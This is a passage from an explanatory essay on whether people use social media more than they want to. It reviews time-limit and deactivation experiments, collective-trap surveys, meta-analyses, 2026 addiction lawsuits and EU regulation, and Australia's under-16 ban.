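Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, tried to measure what share of people's use of these products is unwanted. They define addiction as habit formation, where using something today increases demand for it tomorrow, combined with self-control problems, where people use more today than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. Each participant installed an Android app called Phone Dashboard, which recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

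The experiment had two treatments, which the researchers assigned randomly and independently of each other. Under the first, participants could set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and participants usually couldn't override it immediately, unlike the limits that Apple and Google provide. They didn't have to set limits and received nothing for doing so. Under the second, participants earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks.

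Allcott and colleagues found that letting people set limits on their use reduced it by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Of those who had the option, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three weeks. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that use reveals what people want, because most people offered limits set effective ones and kept them after trying them.

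The payments tested whether the apps were habit-forming. While the payments lasted, participants used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group. They used them for 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the next three weeks. Participants correctly predicted that the effect would persist, but they hardly reduced their use in advance when they knew a payment period was coming. They seemed to know that the apps were habit-forming but to take little account of it when they used them.

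The headline estimate, that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, comes from combining these results in an economic model. The model starts with the 22-minute effect of the limits and adds the effect of habit, because someone who scrolls less today also wants to scroll less tomorrow, and the reductions build over a long period. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how quickly habits fade, and most of the alternatives the researchers tried made it larger. The 16% reduction is more certain because they observed it directly. By either figure, people would have chosen most of their use in advance.

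*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, shows that participants varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, about 42% didn't want to change how much time they spent on their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. So the view that people use these products more than they want to is true of many users but largely false of many others.

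The brief also estimates that overuse causes a loss of $4.62 per person over three weeks, about $80 a year, or $20.3 billion for all American social media users. Estimates of the consumer surplus from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. These have all the weaknesses of willingness-to-accept surveys, but even the lowest is more than twice the estimated loss. As the economists say, people can use a product more than they would like and still benefit a lot from it.

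Several features of the experiment might have inflated its results. The surveys guided participants to set limits that matched the screen time they called ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that the feature would have had less effect without this guidance. Some people may also have set limits to please the researchers. The researchers reply that participants kept their limits for weeks, and that those who used limits also tended to show in other ways that they wanted to restrain their use. For instance, 24% said they valued the payment scheme above an equivalent sum of money because they wanted an incentive to cut down.

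Other features of the experiment might have made the estimate too low. When the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population, the share of use due to self-control problems went up. The data also predate the spread of short videos across most platforms. The participants were all adults, with an average age of 34, so the experiment didn't measure how much teenagers overuse these apps.

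Outside the experiment, few people use the limits that come with their phones, perhaps because they don't want them. Another explanation, given in the 2026 brief, is that the settings are buried in menus and most can be overridden at the moment of temptation. In the experiment, some participants could extend a limit immediately, others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. The idea behind the delay is that an urge often fades quickly, so someone who still wants the app after two minutes may have a good reason to use it.

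### Is the reflective self the real one?

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences, and their equations give the impulsive self's enjoyment no weight. A critic of preference purification, such as Robert Sugden, would object that this decides by assumption which of two conflicting wishes counts.

The assumption greatly affects the results. In the third row of the table, nine unwanted items reduce the user's utility by 9, to 1. If she enjoys each of those items half as much as she would have enjoyed her alternative, and we count that enjoyment, the loss falls to 4.5 and her utility rises to 5.5. If she enjoys them just as much as the alternative, she loses nothing, and the long session is as good for her as the short one. A hedonist would have to count this enjoyment, and would want to know whether people feel better when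 they scroll less.

The experiment gives the critique only modest support on that question. Participants who were paid to cut down scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, less than half of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. Most of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance, as was the 0.04 rise in the index from the limits alone. People did clearly come closer to spending the amount of time they thought ideal, and this matters most on the informed-desire account.

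People can also misjudge what is good for them when they plan ahead. Someone planning her day at breakfast may underestimate how much rest she will need by the evening. The economists define a self-control problem as using more than one would have chosen in advance, but the same gap could equally mean that people plan to use less than is good for them. The design of the limits also favored the earlier plan, because changes took effect only the next day, so a person who wanted ten more minutes at eleven at night could not change that night's limit.

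Still, the case for siding with the reflective self is stronger here than in Infante and colleagues' cafeteria, where Joe takes whichever dessert is in front and may have no settled view about cake and fruit. Each day, participants in the experiment could have loosened their limits for the next day, but most kept them for weeks, so they were probably not acting on a passing mood of self-improvement. They also knew what living with the limits was like. The limits had more effect on people who had said beforehand that they wanted to cut down, as we would expect if they meant it.

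People sometimes want to stop while they are still scrolling, not just when they look back the next morning. More than a third of participants said they often or always used their phones for longer than intended, and nearly as many often told themselves "just a few more minutes" before putting them down. Someone who says this already wants to stop, so her case is close to the failures of self-control for which Sugden makes an exception.

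These arguments apply less well to children. As Allcott and colleagues note, adolescents may not yet have settled long-term preferences about social media, so the question of what they would choose on reflection may not have a clear answer. A parent or court deciding what is good for a 12-year-old has to rely more on how the child feels and sleeps, and whether she is learning and seeing friends.

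### Verdicts and regulation in 2026

American courts have begun to rule on whether companies are responsible for addictive design, mainly in cases about children. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. The case, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, was the first of thousands of social media addiction suits to reach trial. The plaintiff, a young woman, says she became addicted to the platforms as a child and that this harmed her mental health. According to the Associated Press article *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury determined that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being.

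The companies asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict, but Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge refused. Meta appealed in July 2026 and YouTube followed a few days later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), so the verdict is not final. A New Mexico jury had returned a verdict the day before the one in Los Angeles. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quotes a campaigner who welcomed the two verdicts together as the end of the industry's freedom to "addict and harm children".

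Most of the later cases ended without a verdict:

| Case | Allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Florida teenager, July 2026 | Addiction to social media | YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled, and he then dropped his case against Meta days before trial |
| US states against Meta, federal court, August 2026 | Meta knew its products could hook children and lied about the danger | Meta settled for $17 billion during the trial |
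| Second Los Angeles trial, October–November 2026 | Features such as endless scrolling hooked young users and harmed their mental health | Meta and then Snap settled during jury selection |

The states' case might have been the fullest public test of the evidence. Law360's *'Profits Won'* reports that their attorney accused Meta of hiding what it knew about harm to mental health, while Meta called its safety practices the best in the industry. But Meta settled before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The $17 billion settlement shows that Meta saw a serious risk in continuing, but it doesn't establish that the allegations were true, since a company may pay to avoid an unpredictable jury or damaging publicity.

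The Los Angeles verdict is better evidence, but about a narrower question than the one Harris raised. A civil jury can find negligence if it thinks it more likely than not that a company failed to take reasonable care and that the failure helped cause the plaintiff's injury. The jurors were judging what happened to one person who started using the platforms as a child, so they didn't have to decide how common such harm is or whether the typical adult scrolls for longer than she would like. The harms in these lawsuits, such as depression and eating disorders, are also much more serious than a wasted evening. A platform could injure a small number of children while most adults were content with their use, or everyone could spend more time on it than they wanted without becoming ill.

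European regulators have focused more directly on product features. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalized recommendations. TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. The legal question is whether TikTok did enough about a risk to its users, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that the design injured a particular person.

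Courts and regulators need a way to distinguish addictive features from ones people simply enjoy, since both increase the time people spend. Allcott and colleagues propose a test based on what people choose in advance. By their definition, autoplay is addictive if people who know what it is like would rather not have it tomorrow, and merely engaging if knowing it makes them want to set aside more time for watching. A platform could run this test by letting users switch each feature off for the following day and recording how many do. The economists call for more research of this kind to inform policy and litigation. Their own experiment limited time in whole apps, so it doesn't show whether a regulator should start with autoplay, notifications or the feed.

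## The view that users are trapped by one another's use

The daily limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment let people cut their own use but not their friends' use. On the third view, their friends' use is the main problem. A student may be right to stay on Instagram while her friends arrange their weekends there, and still be worse off than if none of them had joined, even if she isn't acting on impulse or mistaken about anything.

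Economists call the effect of one person's choice on somebody else an externality. They usually expect each new user to make a network more valuable to its other users. According to the trap argument, each new user also harms people who stay off the network. For example, a student who hasn't joined misses more as more of her friends join.

### A payoff example

Maya, a hypothetical student, puts a dollar value on a month in each of four situations. She assigns zero to a month in which neither she nor her friends use the app.

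| | Friends are on the app | Friends are off the app |
|---|---|---|
| Maya is on | −$20 | +$30 |
| Maya is off | −$70 | $0 |

Suppose a user's friends are all on an app, and a month of using it with them leaves her $20 worse off than a month in which nobody used it. Staying off while her friends remained would leave her $70 worse off, because she would miss the jokes and the invitations. She would therefore want at least $50 to leave by herself, but she would pay up to $20 for everyone, including her, to leave.

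Suppose 1,000 students all feel as Maya does. An economist using the standard surplus method would ask each student how much she would have to be paid to leave the app while everyone else stayed, and would report a total benefit of $50,000 a month. But the students are collectively $20,000 a month worse off than if nobody had the app. The economist has correctly measured what each student gains by being on the app when everyone else is, but not how the app's existence affects them.

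The +$30 is why they can't simply agree to quit. If everyone else left, Maya would do better by going back, perhaps because she would enjoy being the one who knows the latest trends. The others would be tempted too, so the agreement would fail. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do worse when everyone defects than when nobody does. If the figure were −$5, because an app without friends is dull, nobody would want to return and one well-organized exit would last.

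### Asking students about leaving together

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this pattern among American undergraduates in the summer of 2023. Their main analysis covers two groups, one of 371 TikTok users and 336 non-users and the other of 235 Instagram users and 25 non-users. The participants were 21 on average, and 68% were women.

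Users made three sets of choices about going without the app for four weeks:

1. **Leaving alone.** A series of offers narrowed down the payment each student would accept to deactivate her account while everyone else at her university stayed on.
2. **Leaving when others might.** The researchers repeated the question, but told her that they would also have offered the other participating students money to leave.
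3. **Leaving together.** Each student imagined deciding for all participants at her university. She first chose between everyone deactivating and everyone staying, with no payment to herself. If she chose deactivation, the researchers asked whether she would still choose it if she could have a sum of money for keeping things as they were. The most she would forgo was her willingness to pay. The other students would receive just enough to compensate them, so she had no need to worry about their losses.

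| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users required to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment required when others might leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average payment users would forgo for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users who chose for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Non-users who chose for everyone to leave | 83% | 56% |
| Users who would prefer a world without the app | 33% | 57% |
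| All respondents who would prefer a world without it | 57% | 58% |

The first and third rows add up to the implied cost of being the only one off the app, $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram. Non-users are already off the app, so their answers provide a rough check. On average, they would give up $65 to have TikTok switched off for everyone else and $39 to have Instagram switched off, though the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people.

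The second row suggests a prisoner's dilemma, because users still wanted to be paid nearly $40 to leave even when other students might be leaving too. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that helping people coordinate may not be enough to end the trap. But in this scenario some students would have stayed, along with everyone outside the university, so the result doesn't show how much people would value an app that all their friends had left.

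The researchers also asked users who preferred a world without the app why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, given by 76% of the Instagram group and 40% of the TikTok group. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction, compared with 11% of the Instagram group. Some people therefore seem to be kept on the app by both other people's use and addiction, and a self-imposed limit would help only with the addiction.

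### Are the answers reliable?

The mass deactivation never happened. The researchers had said they would run it at any university where they recruited two-thirds of the students, but no university reached that share. They acknowledge that their wording came close to deception. Participants in the Instagram round put the chance of the deactivation going ahead at 45% on average, so they didn't treat the choice as purely hypothetical. But none of them had experienced a month with the whole campus off the app, and people may misjudge what that would be like.

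Each student was also very unlikely to be the one who decided, so she could express disapproval of TikTok at almost no expected cost. Even so, Sunstein (2026) considers the student experiment the most revealing of the three studies he discusses in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, and concludes that many users would be better off if these platforms didn't exist.

Bursztyn and colleagues put the same questions to 272 users of navigation apps such as Google Maps, to see whether students would vote to abolish any digital product. Only 5% preferred a world without the apps, and on average the 272 users would have had to be paid to agree to a collective shutdown. They still valued the apps less when asked about leaving together than when asked about leaving alone, although few people use a map for fear of missing out. Dislike of large technology companies, or of other people's phone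 use, could explain part of that drop, and therefore part of the drop for social media too. The drop for Instagram was significantly larger, however.

The students' hypothetical rankings are harder to believe than their choices with money attached, and deserve less weight. When TikTok users ranked three outcomes, 33% ranked quitting alone first. They could have done that at any time, yet only 8% had been willing to quit alone without payment. In the navigation group, a quarter ranked everyone quitting maps first, five times as many as wanted a world without maps.

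The sample probably overstates how many users would prefer a world without the platform. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, which is a large share but not a majority.

In 2026, WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* described the experiment as unreplicated. The same four economists restated their results in a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026). They disclose there that some of them have founded a company, Nomo, to organize collective breaks from social media. This commercial interest makes independent replication more valuable.

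Other recent work suggests limits to the argument without testing it directly. In the model in *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026), chasing likes instead of posting one's true views makes users worse off overall only when the topic is moderately intense. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) studied 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X. They attribute between 8% and 24% of each platform's value to users' direct connections, which suggests that most of the value comes from something else. But their valuations assume everyone else stays, so the study can't show whether users would rather the platform didn't exist.

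### Who counts as everyone?

In the study by Bursztyn and colleagues, leaving together meant that participating students at one university would leave for four weeks. The Instagram users estimated that 60% of their mutual friends on the platform were fellow college students, so a campus covers much of a student's social life but not her family or friends at home.

Users answer differently when "everyone" means the whole world rather than their campus. Among TikTok users, 60% chose a month without it on campus, but only 33% preferred a world without it. Among Instagram users, the share rose from 46% to 57%. TikTok users may want a month's break without losing the videos for good, whereas Instagram users may mainly want relief from people they know, wherever those people are. This is a guess, because the two questions also differed in duration and in whether money was involved.

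Any collective exit also harms the people who like the product. Most Instagram users in the experiment (54%) chose to keep it on campus, and the median user would have required about $10 to give it up collectively. The average valuation, however, was −$6, because users who wanted Instagram gone placed larger dollar values on their preference. A majority vote among users would therefore have kept Instagram even though a decision based on their total valuations would have removed it.

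The people who would lose most may have needs that their classmates don't share. Aral and colleagues found that job seekers valued LinkedIn more than other users did. On every platform, people valued connections to family and to those they often saw in person more than connections to people they knew only online. Much of that contact could continue by other means, but a student whose closest friends live abroad might find it harder to replace. The 2026 brief acknowledges that many users benefit. For adults, it favors warning labels, regulation of particular features or perhaps moderate taxes over a broad ban.

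### Why better data on each user would miss the trap

If a survey asks Maya the next morning whether she is glad she used the app, she may say yes, because she heard about Saturday's party there. Her answer is calm, informed and true, but it reflects a situation in which her friends use the app. So do the payment she would want for quitting alone and any time limit she sets at breakfast. Unlike the late-night scroller, she has no conflict between an impulsive self and a reflective one. She wants to use the app while her friends do, but she would rather live in a world where it didn't exist. An informed-desire theorist has to say which of these preferences a measure of benefit should track.

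A company can even improve its figures by making it worse to be off its app. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments on videos from people without accounts, and X doesn't show them full threads. If such a change lowered the value to Maya of being off the app from −$70 to −$90, the amount she would have to be paid to leave by herself would rise from $50 to $70, even though she enjoyed the app no more than before. Retention would probably rise too.

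A/B tests don't solve this problem, because users of both versions usually belong to the same network. If the network harms both groups equally, comparing them won't reveal the harm. Trials in which one person leaves alone have a related limitation. *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions* (2019) shows mathematically that when people's choices affect one another, records of those choices may determine only a range for the effect on welfare, and the range can include both gains and losses. Adding more users to the data doesn't remove that uncertainty. Researchers would have to ask about collective alternatives, or change the product for whole schools or towns at once.

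### Bans for under-16s as collective exit

A ban on accounts for children is meant to take a whole peer group off social media together. Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton make a theoretical case for this with their "Bad Networks" model. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) describes the model's two kinds of user: "instigators", who join early for visibility and status, and "resistors", who dislike the platform but join once the disadvantages of staying away become too great. A tax equal to the harm each user does may fail to break up such a network, because one person's departure barely changes its size. A ban could work by removing the instigators.

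Australia was the first country to try a ban on social media accounts for under-16s. Since 10 December 2025, large platforms have had to take reasonable steps to prevent such accounts or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have moved towards similar laws.

Early results show that few children have left. Figures from the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, appear in Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026):

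| Under-16s in Australia | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

Most of those who had accounts before the ban kept them or opened new ones, which the regulator blames on weak age checks. University of Newcastle researchers who followed 408 adolescents also found that more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months, some through fake accounts or those of friends and family. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), daily use held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15. Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that children's use of AI chatbots did not change significantly, so chatbots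 don't seem to have replaced social media.

If the trap argument is right, a ban that most children evade could harm those who obey it. Suppose Maya is 15 and the value she gets from using or leaving an app changes in proportion to the share of her friends on it. If she complies while 80% of them stay, her month is worth −$56, compared with −$20 when everyone, including her, was on the app. A classmate with the same preferences who evades the ban gets −$10. Complying leaves Maya better off than before the ban only if the share of her friends still on the app falls below about 29%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the first months of Australia's ban are a poor test of collective exit. Those months tested a rule against holding accounts while most children's friends were still online.

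The evidence that young people would choose to leave together comes from students aged 18 to 30. Younger teenagers might fear exclusion more or value the apps more. Either way, a government can defend a ban as child protection without claiming that children want it.

Australia's High Court heard two challenges to the law on 3 and 4 November 2026, one from Reddit and one from the Digital Freedom Project, an advocacy group. Reddit's lawyer called the ban a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026) reports that the government defended the ban as a "modest" step to reduce harm. The court has yet to rule.

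## Are people better off when they stop?

Unlike a survey such as Moment's, a deactivation experiment can distinguish people who scroll because they are lonely from people who are lonely because they scroll. Researchers recruit people who use a product, pay a randomly chosen group to stop for some weeks, and compare that group with the rest. Random assignment means both groups should be about equally lonely at the start, so a later difference probably comes from stopping. This advantage is lost when people choose for themselves whether to stop. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* acknowledges that the young people who opted for a one-week break may have differed in motivation or symptoms from those who didn't.

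Even in randomized experiments, there is no placebo for a break from Facebook, so participants know which group they are in and may report what they expect to feel. To reduce this problem, some researchers also pay the comparison group to quit, but only for a day or a week, so that everyone has agreed to stop and feels part of the same study.

A short break also can't undo what years of use have done. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Duolingo, a language-learning app. Long-time users who stopped for a week would speak about as well as before, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Harms from social media might linger in the same way. A break can also feel worse before it feels better. Smokers who quit are often irritable for the first two weeks, so a two-week trial could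 make smoking look good for them.

Quitting also removes the whole product, including things like a cousin's wedding photos. So a deactivation experiment, like the surplus estimates, can't show whether people would be better off with a Facebook that ranked posts differently.

### Four weeks without Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, asked 2,743 American Facebook users for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, ending just after the 2018 midterm elections. About 61% named less than $102. The researchers paid a random third of these people $102 to deactivate and offered the rest nothing, then compared the 580 people in the paid group with the 1,081 in the unpaid group. They checked profile pages several times a day and found the paid group's accounts deactivated 90% of the time. Participants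 could keep using Messenger, Facebook's separate chat app.

| Outcome | Effect of four weeks off Facebook |
|---|---|
| Overall well-being | 0.09 SD better |
| Life satisfaction | 0.12 SD better |
| Anxiety | 0.10 SD better |
| Depression | 0.09 SD better |
| Happiness | 0.08 SD better |
| Feelings reported by daily text message | No effect distinguishable from chance |
| News knowledge | 0.19 SD lower |

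Leaving Facebook freed an hour a day on average. People reported spending less time on other social media and more time watching television alone and being with friends and family. They spent 15% less time on news and scored slightly lower on a ten-question news quiz, about 7.1 instead of 7.3. Their views on policy also became less polarized, which may be good for a democracy without being good for them.

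Allcott and colleagues estimated that quitting Facebook improved well-being by 25–40% as much as psychological interventions such as self-help or individual therapy. A survey alone would have suggested a much larger effect. At the start of the study, heavier Facebook users reported lower well-being, and that gap was nearly three times as large as the effect of quitting. Unhappy people may spend more time on Facebook, or something else, such as low income, may lead to both unhappiness and heavier use.

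The break suited some people much better than others. One participant went back to reading books and playing the piano. Another, a self-described introvert who spent a lot of time alone, felt cut off. On average, people gained less from quitting if they were already happier or had more offline social contact. The researchers found no sign that quitting helped people who mostly scroll more than people who post and comment, although earlier studies had suggested that passive use was the harmful kind.

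About 80% of those who left Facebook for four weeks thought it had been good for them. A month after the study ended, they reported using the Facebook app 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group, or 23% less. Among iPhone users who copied the figure from their phone's settings, the difference was only 8% and could have been due to chance. Some people may have reported how much they intended to use the app rather than how much they actually did. Nine weeks after the study, 5% of those who had left still had deactivated accounts, compared with 2.5% of the comparison group.

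The researchers also asked people, before and after the break, how much they would need to be paid to stay off Facebook for a further four weeks. Relative to the comparison group, people who had taken the break lowered their price by up to 14%. They had evidently overestimated how much they would miss Facebook, but not by much. The evidence against revealed preference would be stronger if they had stayed away afterwards or asked for half as much. People also raised their price for the next four weeks when they had just heard that they would receive $102 for the first four, apparently because they still had that figure in mind.

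### A larger experiment with smaller effects

Two of the same economists helped to lead a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who each spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but under the project's terms the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta couldn't block publication.

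Participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram by 0.041. The version published in November 2026 gives the same estimates.

The Facebook result is very unlikely to be chance, but the Instagram result is less secure. Its p-value of 0.016 would count as statistically significant on its own. However, the study had 61 outcomes, most of them political, and with that many comparisons a few will usually look significant by luck. The researchers had therefore committed in advance to correcting for the number of outcomes, which raised the Instagram figure to 0.14, above their limit of 0.05.

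Only a very large trial could have found effects this small. By the usual rule of thumb, a study needs two groups of about 4,400 people each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. The largest earlier trial that Allcott and colleagues found had 1,955 people in total.

In a review of 419 trials, psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improved well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram about 15%. Leaving Facebook would move its typical user from the 50th percentile of well-being to a little above the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the effect was equivalent to about four people in every hundred saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

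About a quarter of participants let the researchers track their phones. Among them, those who left Facebook used it for 37 minutes a day less, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram used it for 20 minutes a day less and, as far as the researchers could tell, spent all of that time on other apps. The Instagram trial therefore mostly compared Instagram with substitutes such as TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, and it provides little evidence about the effects of giving up such apps altogether. The 2018 participants had described a larger shift to life offline, but they were relying on memory.

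Women aged 18 to 24 gained most from leaving Instagram (0.111 standard deviations), and people over 35 gained most from leaving Facebook. The Instagram pattern fits public worries about young women. But the researchers hadn't specified these groups in advance for this outcome, so both patterns need to be tested in a new trial. The timing may also matter, because the mood of people who kept using the platforms dipped by 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations around the election, and quitting offset more than half of that dip. But quitting didn't clearly do more for people who were more involved in politics.

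### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into one estimate, have reached conflicting conclusions about social media breaks. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and concluded that the average effect was no different from zero. According to Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, he then announced that cutting social media time has "NO impact on mental health".

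Critics said that Ferguson had misread some of the studies. *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, published in After Babel, the newsletter of the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, cites an experiment in which people spent 30 minutes using social media, on a treadmill, studying or sitting. Ferguson counted it as his strongest evidence that social media benefits people, although the original researchers had concluded the opposite. A statistician's reply, *A Response to Jonathan Haidt's Response*, called the critics' own recalculation "completely inappropriate" and objected to their claim that breaks of several weeks clearly help.

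Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025) published a more useful reanalysis in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*. They dropped seven of Ferguson's studies that hadn't asked anyone to cut down on social media and sorted the rest by length. People who cut down did worse in trials shorter than a week but better in trials of a week or more, so averaging all the trials together gives an effect near zero.

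Other teams combined different sets of trials. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) includes trials of both quitting and cutting down. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (Lemahieu, Vander Zwalmen and colleagues, 2025) includes only trials of quitting. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025) covers only depression. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a preprint from June 2026, covers several outcomes. In the table, effects are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that people got better.

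| Meta-analysis | Evidence pooled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson (2024) | 27 studies | No different from zero |
| Thrul and colleagues | 20 of the same studies | −0.175 in trials under a week, +0.156 in longer ones |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 articles, 5,544 people | +0.17 for well-being |
| Lemahieu and colleagues | 10 studies, 4,674 people | No significant effect on positive mood, negative mood or life satisfaction |
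| *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* | 10 trials, 1,491 people | +0.25 for depression |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 studies, 7,160 people | +0.22 for depression, +0.19 for anxiety, +0.36 for well-being |

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Lemahieu and colleagues' null result is for mood and life satisfaction, while the two clearest positive results are for symptoms of depression, which include low energy as well as low mood. Someone who gives up late-night scrolling might be less tired without being more cheerful. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the preprint's largest effect is on well-being.

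Trial length explains Ferguson's low average, and the pattern Thrul and colleagues found is what we would expect if the first few days off are unpleasant. It is less clear that benefits keep growing after that. The preprint found larger effects on depression in longer trials, but the other three teams found no consistent relationship with length. In the 2018 Facebook experiment, answers to daily text messages showed no upward trend over the four weeks. The 2020 experiment had the longest break of any comparable trial and some of the smallest effects.

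If half the people told to quit keep scrolling, a simple comparison with the control group will show only about half the effect of quitting. Both Facebook experiments adjusted for this, so non-compliance doesn't explain why their effects were small. Oddly, trials that asked people to cut down had twice as large an effect on depression as trials that asked them to quit altogether. The difference could be chance, but people who cut down may also keep the most valuable part of their use, such as messages from friends.

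None of these meta-analyses can have included the 2020 election experiment, because 31,282 people completed it, more than four times as many as the largest meta-analysis covered. Published results from small trials tend to overstate effects, since small trials that find nothing are less likely to be published. Among the seven earlier trials that Allcott and colleagues reviewed, the largest effect (0.47 standard deviations) came from a study of 140 people, while the average, weighted by precision, was 0.11. Adults who agree to take part in such trials most likely do benefit, but by less than 0.2 standard deviations, and perhaps by less than 0.1.

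The preprint goes much further, estimating that a short worldwide reduction in social media use could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. Most of its trials lasted one to three weeks and involved people of college age, who cut back without everyone they knew doing the same. Ferguson hasn't changed his view either. In *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health* (2026), he writes that there has never been consistent, dramatic evidence linking social media to young people's mental health. A real effect could be too small to meet that standard.

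### When people don't keep to the limit

The new null results include four experiments with more than 870 participants, published in *Clinical Psychological Science* and described in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026). The researchers wanted to repeat an influential 2018 study by Melissa Hunt and colleagues, who had asked undergraduates to limit Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram to ten minutes each a day. Hunt's group found less loneliness among students who cut back, and less depression among those of them who had started out badly depressed.

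In the first three experiments reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being*, 644 iPhone users under 30 either carried on as usual or tried to limit social media for three weeks, generally to 30 minutes a day. They had been averaging nearly three hours. Of the 346 people with a limit who provided later data, only 10% stayed under 30 minutes in even one week. In the fourth experiment, which had 229 participants, the researchers raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders. Over 21 days, more than half of those with the limit never met it, and two people met it every day. The groups did not differ meaningfully in well-being in any of the experiments.

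These experiments tested the effect of telling people to cut down, so they reveal little about the effect of actually cutting down. Suppose that getting down to 30 minutes a day improves well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, and that one person in ten manages it while the rest don't change. The group's average would improve by only 0.02 standard deviations. Researchers would need around 40,000 people in each group to detect that reliably, and the fourth experiment had a little over a hundred.

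Andrea Howard, the senior researcher, notes that the participants weren't especially motivated to change. A critic of engagement optimization might conclude that they couldn't stop even when they tried, but people who ignore a limit they never wanted haven't tried and failed. In the experiment on self-set limits, by contrast, most people chose a limit and kept it. Distress may also matter. Dolan (2026), in *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness*, reports a trial in which a one-hour cap did help young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety.

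### Meta's internal experiment

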